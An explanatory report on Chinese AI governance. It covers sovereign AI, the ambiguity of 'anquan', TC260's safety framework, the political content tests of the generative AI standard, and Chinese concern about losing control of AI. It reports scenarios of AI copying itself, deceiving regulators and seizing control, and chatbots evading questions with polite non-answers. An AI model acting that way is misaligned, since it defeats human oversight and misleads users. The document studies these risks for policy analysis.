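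The change affected enforcement as well as vocabulary. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to stop prioritizing cases of disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others. Biased algorithms usually cause harm this way, since people rarely program them to discriminate. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's AI risk framework. *From innovation to deployment* (Wu, 2025) describes the plan as built around removing barriers to American leadership. On the day the plan came out, Trump also issued an order on "Preventing Woke AI" in federal purchasing.

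The United States signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2024, as Irish Tech News reported, and it still adheres to the OECD principles, including the passage on gender inequality. But in February 2025 it refused to sign the Paris summit's statement on inclusive AI, which China signed. Unlike Chinese officials, the Trump administration seldom presents inclusion as an aim of AI policy. The contrast with China is now clearest in European law.

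### Where the texts overlap

OECD governments do recognize inequality between countries, noting in the preamble that AI may have "disparate effects within, and between societies and economies". They also encourage governments to share AI knowledge, which they define to include data, code, models and training programmes.

But they promise much less than China asks for. They provide for sharing "as appropriate" and treat developing countries mainly as partners who should help "to advance these principles". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) notes that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. Chinese scholars are therefore right that these Western texts offer poor countries little help in obtaining the technology.

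China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* require companies to take "effective measures" to "prevent the creation of discrimination" based on race, ethnicity, faith, nationality, region, sex, age, profession or health. The duty covers algorithm design, training data and the service itself, and users can report violations to the authorities. China's 2023 Initiative proposes a similar principle for the whole world.

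The list of protected traits is long but omits political opinion, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The preceding paragraph of the Chinese measures also bans content that incites separatism or undermines national unity. A Uyghur or Tibetan user could in theory complain about a model that insults their ethnic group, but the same rules would stop the model from arguing for their region's independence. The authorities who receive the complaint also enforce the political limits, whereas the European convention requires independent oversight.

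China and the Western powers have also endorsed each other's language. In 2019 the G20 leaders, including Xi, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD text. The United States supported China's 2024 UN resolution on capacity building, according to Geopolitechs.

### The case for sovereign AI

Zhang Shuyan, a doctoral student, and Chen Zhimin, who directs the Fudan centre, make the strongest Chinese argument for putting states first. *The Rise of "Sovereign AI" in the Global South* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) defines sovereign AI as state-led AI governance that balances industry and risk at home and seeks independence and influence abroad.

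The phrase "sovereign AI" became popular through Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. In Dubai in February 2024 he urged countries to produce AI with their own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. Zhang and Chen point out that this advice helps Nvidia sell chips. They argue that governments also have to deal with the political, social and cultural risks of AI. They distinguish sovereign AI from "AI sovereignty", the legal claim that a state may regulate AI on its territory. A state may have that right but lack the practical means to control the technology.

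Their case proceeds from four features of AI:

1. **Speed and unpredictability.** Models change within months while laws take years, and even developers can't fully explain what their systems do. Zhang and Chen compare the result to a "state of exception", a term from the German jurist Carl Schmitt for a crisis in which normal rules fail and the sovereign decides. Companies can't take this role, because they decide in private and for profit.
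2. **Breadth.** AI affects defence, jobs, public order and culture together, and only a state can coordinate all of these. Part of its task is to make sure that models' output fits local culture and values.
3. **Movement across borders.** Data, models, money and engineers come from many countries, so no state can do everything alone. The goal is control over the technology, which does not require owning all of it.
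4. **Concentrated rule-making.** Zhang and Chen cite a finding that employees of companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM held over 60% of the key posts in the group that drafted an international standard for managing AI. Countries outside such groups need a collective voice.

In a footnote, they explain that they write of "diversity" in global governance, rather than the "pluralism" foreign scholars often prefer, because they want to stress the differences between sovereign states. Pluralism draws attention to the companies and international organizations that work alongside states. Few Chinese texts are this open about defining inclusion in terms of states.

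They also offer evidence of dependence. More than 70% of Nigerian government bodies keep their data with Amazon or Microsoft, and low- and middle-income countries have less than 6% of the world's computing centres. Another figure, that 118 countries are almost entirely excluded from discussions of AI governance, is misleading. It comes from a UN advisory body's count of countries that belonged to none of seven non-UN initiatives, including the OECD principles and the Council of Europe convention. Those countries can still debate AI at the General Assembly.

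### Brazil and Indonesia

Zhang and Chen present Brazil as a government that took charge of its AI industry. Critics faulted its 2021 strategy for lacking a detailed budget. A plan for 2024–2028 then committed about $4 billion, including $2.5 billion for business innovation and $0.9 billion for infrastructure and development. In December 2024 the Senate passed a bill that sorts AI systems by their risk to human life and fundamental rights. Brazil also used its presidencies of the G20 in 2024 and the BRICS group of emerging economies in 2025 to seek more influence for developing countries.

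Indonesia began further behind, with about 57 million people lacking a stable internet connection. It has had a national strategy since 2020, and a 2025 draft plan proposes a "sovereign AI fund". A 2022 law regulates the transfer of personal data abroad. Chinese companies supply much of the technology. Tencent has promised $500 million by 2030, and in June 2025 the payments company GoTo Financial moved its systems to Alibaba's data centre in Jakarta, which keeps the data in the country. When the Southeast Asian states wrote joint AI guidelines, Indonesia defended each member's right to set its own rules.

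These examples show that developing countries want more control over AI and that their governments can organize the effort. They are weaker evidence for Zhang and Chen's conclusion that sovereign AI improves a country's technology, because they consist mostly of plans, laws and investment promises. Zhang and Chen credit sovereign AI for Brazil's progress, but the ranking they cite, 15th in AI research, dates from 2022, two years before the funded plan. They also chose two large countries that had already made progress and didn't compare them with any country that lacked a strategy. A small, poor country might not be able to afford the same policy.

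Foreign companies also remain important in both countries. Microsoft's 2024 pledge to Brazil, 14.7 billion reais over three years, was worth about two-thirds of the government's plan. Indonesian courts can reach GoTo's data more easily in Jakarta than abroad, but Alibaba still owns the servers and cloud software. Zhang and Chen's distinction between control and ownership is useful here, but they do not explain how a government could keep control if its supplier raised prices or withdrew.

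Brazil's bill also weakens the contrast between Chinese and European ideas. Brazil is a sovereign state in the Global South, and its own Senate chose to organize its AI rules around individual rights. So a country can be independent in AI and still protect its citizens' rights, though the sovereign AI argument doesn't require it to.

### Whose culture does the state protect?

The main objection to state-centred inclusion is that it may strengthen governments against their own people. A ministry that controls the data centres, licenses the models and judges their output can use these powers to improve clinics and schools, but it can also use them to track critics or exclude a minority's language and history from the national model. Zhang and Chen want the state to protect citizens from companies, but they don't propose any way to protect citizens from the state. This gap is more noticeable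 because they cite the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben on the state of exception, an idea he used to warn that governments make emergency powers permanent.

Criticism also comes from within Fudan. Wu expects China's approach to spread digital access but finds its promises of inclusivity "state-centric" and lacking in "operational substance". He questions whether the approach will reduce inequality or reshape it to China's technological advantage.

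Johanna Costigan, editor-at-large of DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, used Taiwan to test China's promise to respect other cultures. Taiwan is developing its own language model to depend less on Chinese data and models. The training material includes Taiwanese government data, ethnic minority languages and text in traditional Chinese characters, rather than the simplified ones used in mainland China. This is close to what supporters of sovereign AI recommend. Although Beijing often calls for respect for other cultures, Costigan finds it hard to imagine it supporting the project.

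She is making a prediction and reports no Chinese action against the model. Beijing could also answer that it regards Taiwan as part of China, so a promise made to sovereign states does not apply. That answer would be consistent, but it would confirm that the promise covers only cultures that belong to states Beijing recognizes. Minorities inside recognized states have the same problem, because their government speaks for them.

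Costigan also takes the appeal of China's offer seriously. She argues that Xi's lines about diversity, which may sound empty in Washington, were written for other audiences. Leaders and citizens of countries without leading AI companies have reason to fear exclusion from the new economy, and most of the world lives in such countries.

### The Chinese reply

China's government answers human-rights criticism by saying that development is itself a human right. A 2016 State Council white paper treats subsistence and development as the primary, basic human rights. In AI policy, diplomats apply the idea to countries. The Ministry of Commerce's text of the 2023 Initiative lists development among "humanity's common values", alongside democracy and freedom. On this view, a right to contest an algorithm's decision means little to someone with no clinic, electricity or internet connection.

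The government adds that no country should impose its values on others. Zhang and Chen argue that China asks nobody to copy its system, whereas the EU's large market leads foreign companies and governments to adopt its rules, an influence known as the "Brussels effect". *China's vision for global AI governance*, an essay from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, likewise calls for respect for different "development paths" and warns against using governance to contain rivals. The Council of Europe's convention gives some support to the complaint about imposing values. In its preamble, the members want to cooperate with other states "that share the same values", and they encourage parties to help outsiders comply with the convention.

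The right to development has a firm basis in international law and politics. The UN General Assembly proclaimed it an "inalienable human right" in 1986, and the United States cast the only vote against. But the declaration gives the right to "every human person and all peoples", and makes the human person "the central subject of development". It also requires states to base their policies on people's "active, free and meaningful participation". A government that cites the declaration to make a claim on richer countries therefore also accepts a duty to its own citizens.

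The argument about imposing values is similarly limited. It is persuasive when a foreign government makes aid or market access conditional on other countries copying its laws, but it does not apply when citizens ask their own government for a fair decision or a chance to complain, because that request comes from inside the country.

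## What does the Chinese word for AI safety cover?

*Anquan* (安全) covers almost anything that could go wrong with AI, including a hacked server, a faulty medical diagnosis, a chatbot answer that offends the Communist Party, a cut in the supply of imported chips, and a machine that escapes human control. English speakers would call some of these safety problems and others security problems, and would put the rest under politics or trade. Chinese speakers also use the word for food safety (*shipin anquan*) and national security (*guojia anquan*), and context makes the meaning clear.

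A translator cannot always tell from context whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a national standard on generative AI, and its Chinese drafters gave it the English title "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the standard in May 2026 and chose "Basic Safety Requirements". CSET's translators reasoned that the drafters were more concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems than with deliberate abuse or sabotage. Readers would expect rules against hackers from the official title and rules against malfunctions from CSET's. The standard has some of each, as well as many rules on political content, which neither title would lead readers to expect.

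Xi's translators used both "safety" and "security" for *anquan* in his line on development and *anquan*. Chinese and American experts tried comparing definitions when they met in Munich in February 2025. They proposed 20 terms on AI risk and exchanged their own definitions of nine, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) from CISS, the Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying founded.

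Chinese specialists distinguish kinds of *anquan*, usually by putting another noun in front of the word. A blue book on AI *anquan* governance from the industry ministry's research academy (CAICT, 2026) contrasts AI *anquan* with the older fields of network and data *anquan*. CAICT finds that in AI, risks arise in more varied places, defences are still experimental, testing is harder, and the usual management methods fit poorly. The added noun shows which technology is at issue, but not whether the danger comes from the machine or from an attacker.

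### A proposal to split the word

Zhao Xingyu, of Wuhan University's cybersecurity school, wants engineers to stop using one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In *Not All anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026) borrows a rule from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in critical systems. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system.

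Safety and security need different kinds of work. Safety engineers look for hazards, breakdowns and limits of performance, and use evidence such as failure rates. Security engineers look for attackers, weak points and stolen access, and test whether they have blocked each route of attack. A self-driving car's camera system can be dangerous because somebody has tampered with it, but also because it does not see well enough, even if it has no fault.

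Zhao uses such a car to show how this confusion can cause harm. Suppose a company argues that it has dealt with every hazard it identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on a software update and changes a setting in the car's perception system. The attack is a security problem, but it invalidates the company's safety argument. If the review documents call everything an "*anquan* problem", reviewers may check only whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask how the company protects its updates.

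He proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and translating security as *anbao* (安保), a word Chinese speakers already use for guarding people and premises. China's embassy in Peru, for instance, has an *anbao* liaison arrangement with the Peruvian police. He rejects *anfang* (安防) because it suggests burglar alarms and surveillance cameras. Existing laws and standards would keep their names, and authors would add the new term beside the old one.

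Zhao answers three objections:

- **The old usage is too well established.** He calls this the strongest objection. His reply is that authors can begin with new papers, textbooks and glossaries. He adds that long use makes the change more urgent, because the ambiguity ends up in forms, checklists and databases, where nobody is present to explain the context.
- ***Anbao* does not sound like a computing term.** Neither did "firewall" or "sandbox" at first. He thinks the association with public order is useful, since attacks on cars and factories are no longer a private matter for computer departments.
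- **Safety and security are intertwined, so why separate them?** Causes, symptoms and treatments are intertwined in medicine too, and doctors still need separate words for them. Engineers who study how a security failure undermines safety need two terms to describe the relationship.

The reply to the first objection is only partly convincing. Companies' forms and checklists tend to follow the official standards, and his plan would not change the names of those standards. So the ambiguity would last longest where he thinks it does the most damage.

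The rule about direction of harm is also not a complete definition, as Zhao concedes. If a terrorist asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, this is a safety problem under the rule, because the system is unharmed and its surroundings are in danger. But the user is hostile, and Zhao's own glossary places misuse under AI security. Political speech fits the scheme even less well. A chatbot that discusses Taiwanese independence has not broken down or been attacked, yet Chinese regulators treat its answer as an *anquan* problem because they want to protect the state.

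### The security of the state

Xi Jinping's "holistic national security concept" (*zongti guojia anquan guan*), official doctrine since 2014, extends national security well beyond military and territorial defense to politics, the economy, culture, technology and other fields. Political security, which chiefly means the party's hold on power, comes first.

The doctrine's influence is visible in the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), a general guide to AI risks from TC260, the Chinese cybersecurity standards committee. The framework lists threats to "ideological security" and the use of AI for "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to shape what a population believes. It also counts foreign export restrictions on chips, software and tools as a safety risk of AI systems, while the US government treats them as a security measure. The Chinese concept of national security is very wide,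 although Xi has complained that other states overstretch the idea.

At a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, someone asked Fu Ying how Chinese people see the risks of AI. According to CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she replied that most people think of them on two levels. The first is the use of AI in fields such as finance, city management and health care, where problems have appeared as fast as the applications, and where regulators and specialized companies are already at work. The second is the development of the technology itself. Here she mentioned the international debate on artificial general intelligence, China's signature of the Bletchley Declaration and its support for testing systems according to their level of risk.

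She then added geopolitical interference as a third level of concern. She said a graph of the 2020s would show innovation rising steeply and China–US relations falling, with the two lines crossing just when people most needed to cooperate. She recalled an AI safety meeting in Beijing in 2019 with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. There she said that if countries use advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

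This third level differs from the others because rivalry is more a reason people fail to deal with AI's dangers than a danger of AI itself. Western researchers who worry about an AI race make a similar argument. Fu Ying, however, blamed the rivalry on American efforts to block China's technological progress, so her list of safety concerns also contains a complaint about US policy. She did not mention control of political content, which is central to China's binding rules, but as a retired diplomat speaking to foreigners in Paris, she had little reason to raise it.

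### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 published version 2.0 of its framework on 15 September 2025, during China's annual cybersecurity week. According to the official announcement, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, CNCERT organized the drafting under the CAC's guidance, working with research institutes and companies. The framework's acknowledgments include Alibaba and Huawei (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). The framework is not binding, but it is the broadest Chinese statement of what regulators and technical experts include in AI *anquan*.

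Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024, has two classes of risk. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as biased training data, opaque algorithms or hidden backdoors. Application risks come from how people use it, such as for fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation. Version 2.0 adds a third class, derivative risks, for AI's wider effects on society and the environment, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards. Geopolitechs says version 1.0 already had this class, but the 2024 text has only the first two.

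Regulators are also supposed to grade each risk, using three factors:

1. how intelligent the system is;
2. what people use it for;
3. how widely they use it.

The scheme has five grades, from low to "extremely serious", and the drafters leave each sector's regulators to adapt it. Sheehan and Singer call it "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", though ten days after the release TC260 was already inviting organizations to help turn it into a formal standard.

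The most discussed changes in version 2.0, from 2025, concern four subjects. The 2024 version already covered the risks in three of them, but more briefly.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | AI could help non-experts design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Training data include the basic theory, and search tools can supply more; extremists and terrorists could exploit this |
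| Open models | Flaws in a base model pass to the models that developers build on it | Criminals can also train "malicious models" more easily from open ones |
| Jobs | AI changes "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education" | Labour loses value compared with capital, technology and data, and demand for traditional labour falls sharply |
| Loss of control | AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans | The same scenario, with a new principle on preventing it, an appendix on trustworthy AI and emergency stop mechanisms |

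The passage on open models matters because Chinese companies publish so many of them and the government generally supports the practice. Sheehan and Singer regard it as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. But the drafters ask only for better assessment of how flaws spread from base models and open-source models.

The passage on jobs shows that *anquan* covers far more than malfunctioning machines. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), China Daily's report on version 2.0, lists other derivative risks: data centres' use of electricity, land and water, people's emotional dependence on chatbots, and changed attitudes to having children. Many Western researchers also study these problems, but seldom as part of the same subject as weapons and cyberattacks. Social order connects them in the Chinese text. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai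 Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, described the aim as protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

To guard against loss of control, the drafters want humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and they propose "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a law and cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to such extreme risks one of the most important updates. He wrote this in an expert explanation published with the release, so his assessment was also part of the official presentation.

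Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for use within China, although TC260 also published it in English. It came out at a domestic event a week before the UN meetings at which China presented a different initiative. Within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the domestic standards needed to carry it out, and those on labelling AI-generated content are now in force. This is good evidence that the drafters expect officials to use the text, but weaker evidence that officials will act on the passages about weapons and loss of control as quickly as they did on labelling, which also helps them police what people publish.

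### One risk, from description to countermeasure

CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes the passage on weapons knowledge in Chinese and English, along with several of the countermeasures. The Chinese heading uses *shikong*, loss of control, for the spread of the knowledge and skills needed for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Here the authorities lose control, because they can no longer keep dangerous knowledge from extremists. "Loss of control" in a Chinese text can therefore mean either a rogue AI or the spread of dangerous knowledge.

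According to the drafters, developers train models on very broad collections of text, including the basic science behind such weapons. Many models can also look up documents while they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Together, this training and retrieval could help a terrorist group design, make and use a weapon, and existing controls would no longer work.

Under the countermeasures, developers should leave sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data, a measure already in version 1.0. Once the model is running, "guardrails" should screen users' inputs and the model's answers, using fixed rules and classifiers that recognize forbidden material. The authorities should set requirements for using AI in fields connected with these weapons. Developers should also test regularly whether a model could lead to a loss of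 control.

None of these measures is sufficient alone. Much of the basic theory is ordinary chemistry and biology, which developers cannot delete without making the model useless to students and doctors. Removing the most sensitive documents from the training data does not help if the model can find them online later. Guardrails run on the provider's computers, so a person who downloads an open model can leave them out. The drafters' worry about malicious versions of open models therefore applies here too, and none of the measures CISS quotes addresses it.

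The English and Chinese texts also differ on testing. In the English that CISS prints, developers "will be required" to test their models regularly. The Chinese beside it has no word for "required" and describes developers as testing regularly. The Chinese is more accurate because the framework is not binding. The passages CISS quotes also give no threshold at which a developer would have to withhold a model.

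In English, specialists might argue over whether this risk belongs to safety or to security, because the model does the harm but a hostile person directs it. The single Chinese word covers both, so the drafters could list the risk without settling the question.

### What companies have to test

Companies that want to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public have to deal with the generative AI standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, as the T in its number, GB/T 45654, indicates. But companies must file their models with the CAC before launch, and the Standardization Administration of China wrote the standard to support that process. Some of the companies it applies to, including Alibaba, Huawei's cloud company and DeepSeek, helped draft it, as did CNCERT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

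The requirements range widely. Companies must look for backdoors in their models and security holes in their code, respect copyright, and obtain people's consent before training on their personal information. Most of the numerical limits, however, concern content:

- Before collecting from a website or other source, the company examines a sample. If more than 5% of it contains "illegal and unhealthy information", the company may not use that source.
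- At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 listed risks. The test applies to the model's raw answers, before any filter corrects them.
- The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and it must answer all others.

The 5% rule could exclude an entire foreign news site, including its weather reports and recipes, because of its political coverage. The 90% rule allows one raw answer in ten to contain a listed risk, though the company can still filter answers before users see them. The last rule limits censorship somewhat, because a company cannot protect itself by having its chatbot refuse every awkward question.

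Violations of the "core socialist values" top the list of 31 risks. According to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, these include undermining national unity and social stability, promoting terrorism and extremism, and endangering national security. Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering every language and type of content they offer, and update it at least once a month. Colville also examined sample questions that one of the standard's drafting bodies had helped create and that sellers marketed as a supplement to the standard. In these samples, advocating human rights can count as threatening state power, and Taiwan's democratization counts as "undermining national unity".

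In July 2025 Colville tried such questions on three models from Chinese companies: GLM-4.5 from Zhipu (now Z.ai), Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1. He asked them in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named no programmes and instead described the government's efforts to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Qwen3 recommended some programmes but added government-sponsored ones and praise for official policy. When he asked Zhipu's model about democratization in Taiwan, it answered that there was "no such thing". The Zhipu and DeepSeek replies about Uyghur culture show that a model can get around the duty to answer by replying politely without providing anything the user asked for.

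Colville's test is small, with only two reported questions. He reached the DeepSeek model through an outside provider, so a filter on DeepSeek's own website would not have applied. That suggests the evasive answer came from the model's training. The standard had not yet taken effect, but companies already knew what regulators wanted because its drafters had based it on a TC260 document from February 2024. All three models are now more than a year old. The result still agrees with the written rules, which are the stronger evidence.

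Colville argues from this that Western researchers exaggerate how far Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety have converged. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, who wrote that China cares about the same safety risks "as us". Sheehan and Singer are more hopeful, but they agree that control of political content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules and expect this to continue. The two accounts mostly describe different documents. The passages that sound familiar to Western safety researchers are in the voluntary framework, while a company must pass political tests before it can launch a chatbot. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter binding rules on training data while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

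### Comparing Chinese, American and European texts

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure the difference using official AI texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, including the EU AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program moved through each text in windows of 15 words or fixed phrases and recorded which terms appeared together. They then built a network for each of the three, with lines connecting terms that often appeared close to one another.

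To find the closest neighbours of "safety" and *anquan*, Guo and Zhang used a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information. For two words *x* and *y* it is

log₂ [P(x,y) / (P(x)·P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x,y),

where P is the share of windows that contain the word or the pair. A score of 0 means that the words meet as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that they always appear together.

| Texts | Closest neighbours of "safety" or *anquan* | Guo and Zhang's reading |
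|---|---|---|
| EU | health (0.52), security (0.32) | AI is a product that needs certification |
| United States | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | AI is an engineering system to improve |
| China | stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23), rights and interests (0.23) | AI is infrastructure that the state must keep stable |

They conclude that the three governments use the same word to mean different things, which they call "structural incommensurability". In their view, talks on AI safety fail mainly because the parties are discussing different things, even when they agree on values.

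The Chinese result fits the documents above, but the evidence is weaker than Guo and Zhang claim. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in just 15 windows of the American texts, the number that a single use of a word produces, so the American finding may depend on one sentence. The European link with health is much firmer, with 715 shared windows. "Stability" occurs only about nine times in the Chinese texts, though nearly always close to *anquan*.

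Guo and Zhang also describe *anquan* as a "super-node" that joins technical matters to politics. But in their tables, *anquan* has 14 of a possible 49 connections in the Chinese network, the same number as "safety" has in both the European and American networks. Its betweenness, a measure of how often a term lies on the shortest route between two others, is about the same as that of "safety" in the American network and lower than in the European one.

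Translation is again a more basic problem with the method. The English texts have separate entries for "safety" and "security", while *anquan* combines them. Guo and Zhang therefore compare the whole of the Chinese idea with half of the English one, and *anquan* was always likely to be associated with more political words. Merging the two English words before counting would have been a fairer test. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts record how governments intend to rule, and that officials may act differently. The passages on weapons in TC260's framework are also evidence that the parties have a common subject, because a British or American official would recognize that danger at once.

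Western usage has changed too. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to assess the risks of the most advanced models. On 14 February 2025, the British government renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused its work on national security and criminal misuse. A few months later, the American institute dropped "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Zhao opens his paper with the British case because it shows that "safety" and "security" are not interchangeable in English. The usual Chinese translation uses *anquan* for both words, so the institute's old and new names are identical in Chinese.

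## Do Chinese leaders and experts fear losing control of AI?

Some of China's most senior computer scientists have warned for years that AI could escape human control, and a few have said that it could wipe out humanity. Party leaders took up the subject later and more cautiously. Since 2024 they and their officials have included loss of control (*shikong*) in plans, standards and speeches, usually describing it as a danger that rules and engineering can contain. Chinese writers also disagree about what people would lose control of.

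### From scientists' warnings to party documents

The early warnings came from people respected by the Chinese government. Gao Wen, who briefed the Politburo on AI in 2018, later wrote a paper and gave lectures on catastrophic risk. Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in August 2024, took these as an early sign that influential scientists had become worried.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects other statements of this kind. In 2020 Fang Binxing, an engineer best known for helping build China's internet censorship system, warned that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. Zeng Yi suggested in 2023 that a superintelligence might see people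 as people see ants, and asked why it should be kind to people who are not kind to other forms of life. Wasil and Durgin searched only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common the worry is. They describe the scholars who fear for human survival as an influential minority.

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has been among the most outspoken experts on the risk of losing control of AI. He told the 2024 World AI Conference that people had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Yao is a prominent figure, and *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) notes that Xi has praised his scientific work in a public letter. Yao also helps convene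 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint statements since 2023. At their Beijing meeting they proposed red lines for AI systems, including copying themselves autonomously and deceiving regulators.

Officials used similar words early on, but usually meant something else. In 2021 the science ministry's expert committee, under Xue Lan, asked that AI always remain under human control. Sheehan found that when party leaders called for "controllable" AI in those years, the context pointed to national security and sovereign control of the technology. In 2024 TC260 made an early official reference to risks from the machines themselves. In a document largely about content, it briefly told chatbot providers to be careful with models that could deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves.

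In July 2024 the party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, and decided to establish a system for supervising AI *anquan*. The decision does not name the risks the system should deal with, which left officials room to read their own concerns into it. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province then wrote in the *People's Daily* that the goal required research on the controllability of large general-purpose models.

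The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI among the risks that authorities must monitor, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) concludes that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes on the scale of a natural disaster. That may read too much into the list, which also includes animal epidemics and financial anomalies, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) points out. The list shows that planners want to monitor AI, but not what kind of accident they expect. Three days after the plan came out, Xi discussed AI at a Politburo session on public security, together with food safety and disaster prevention.

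The Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, the first since Gao's. Xi warned of "unprecedented" risks and called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He spent much more of the session on chips, software and self-reliance, to judge from CSET's translation of the state media summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* noted that the summary mentions neither artificial general intelligence nor superintelligence. The invited speaker, Zheng Nanning, specialized in computer vision and pattern recognition, not large language models.

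At the end of 2025, experts were still much more worried than officials about losing control of AI. TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle in version 2.0 of its framework in September. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in November CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. CAICT gave data leaks from chatbots medium priority and loss of control over general AI "medium-low" priority, because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely to come soon. For loss of control, it advised long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

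That same month Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, led a report for the World Internet Conference that proposed international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and stopping the release of models. But the conference's main speeches hardly mentioned AI. In domestic law, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at CASS, wanted the State Council to have the power to suspend the development of a high-risk AI technology, under strict conditions to prevent abuse.

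### What Xi said in 2026

The public record does not show Xi using the term "loss of control" at the Politburo's study session on future industries on 30 January 2026. Yu Xiaohui, the president of CAICT, was the speaker. In the published summary, which appears in Chinese and in translation in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asks officials only to "guard against related risks". Arcesati of MERICS wrote in DigiChina's forum that Xi had warned about loss of control at this session, while discussing future technologies in general. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* attributes the phrase to state media reports that followed the session. Journalists may have drawn on a fuller version of his remarks.

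Regulators became more specific in the months that followed. In February CAICT added a category for frontier risks to its main set of AI safety tests, covering deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). In May the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. It requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users must keep the final decision (The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). *Shikong* has a modest, practical meaning here, which would include an agent deleting the wrong files.

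On 8 July Xi told a national science conference that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI was increasingly evident. Nine days later, in Shanghai, he asked how people should "get along with thinking machines". He then warned of AI's "inherent and secondary risks" and called for AI that is always under human control.

Arcesati considers this speech Xi's first known reference to *shikong* specifically in AI. English readers could easily have missed it, because the summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs does not contain the words "loss of control". She also thinks his mention of "inherent" risks may reflect worry about flaws in model design. But Xi took the terms "inherent" and "secondary" (derivative) risks from TC260's framework, where inherent risks include ordinary faults such as biased data. The term is therefore weak evidence that he was thinking of misaligned AI, meaning a system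 that pursues goals its developers did not intend. His demand for human control is stronger evidence, though Chinese officials had been asking for that since 2021.

The speech soon affected the regulators' text. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, takes up Xi's four questions about AI and repeats his wording on risk awareness. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own improvement. The framework asks readers to be alert to whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed human foresight and control, and a new appendix covers managing the risks of agents. It still calls promoting innovation the "first priority".

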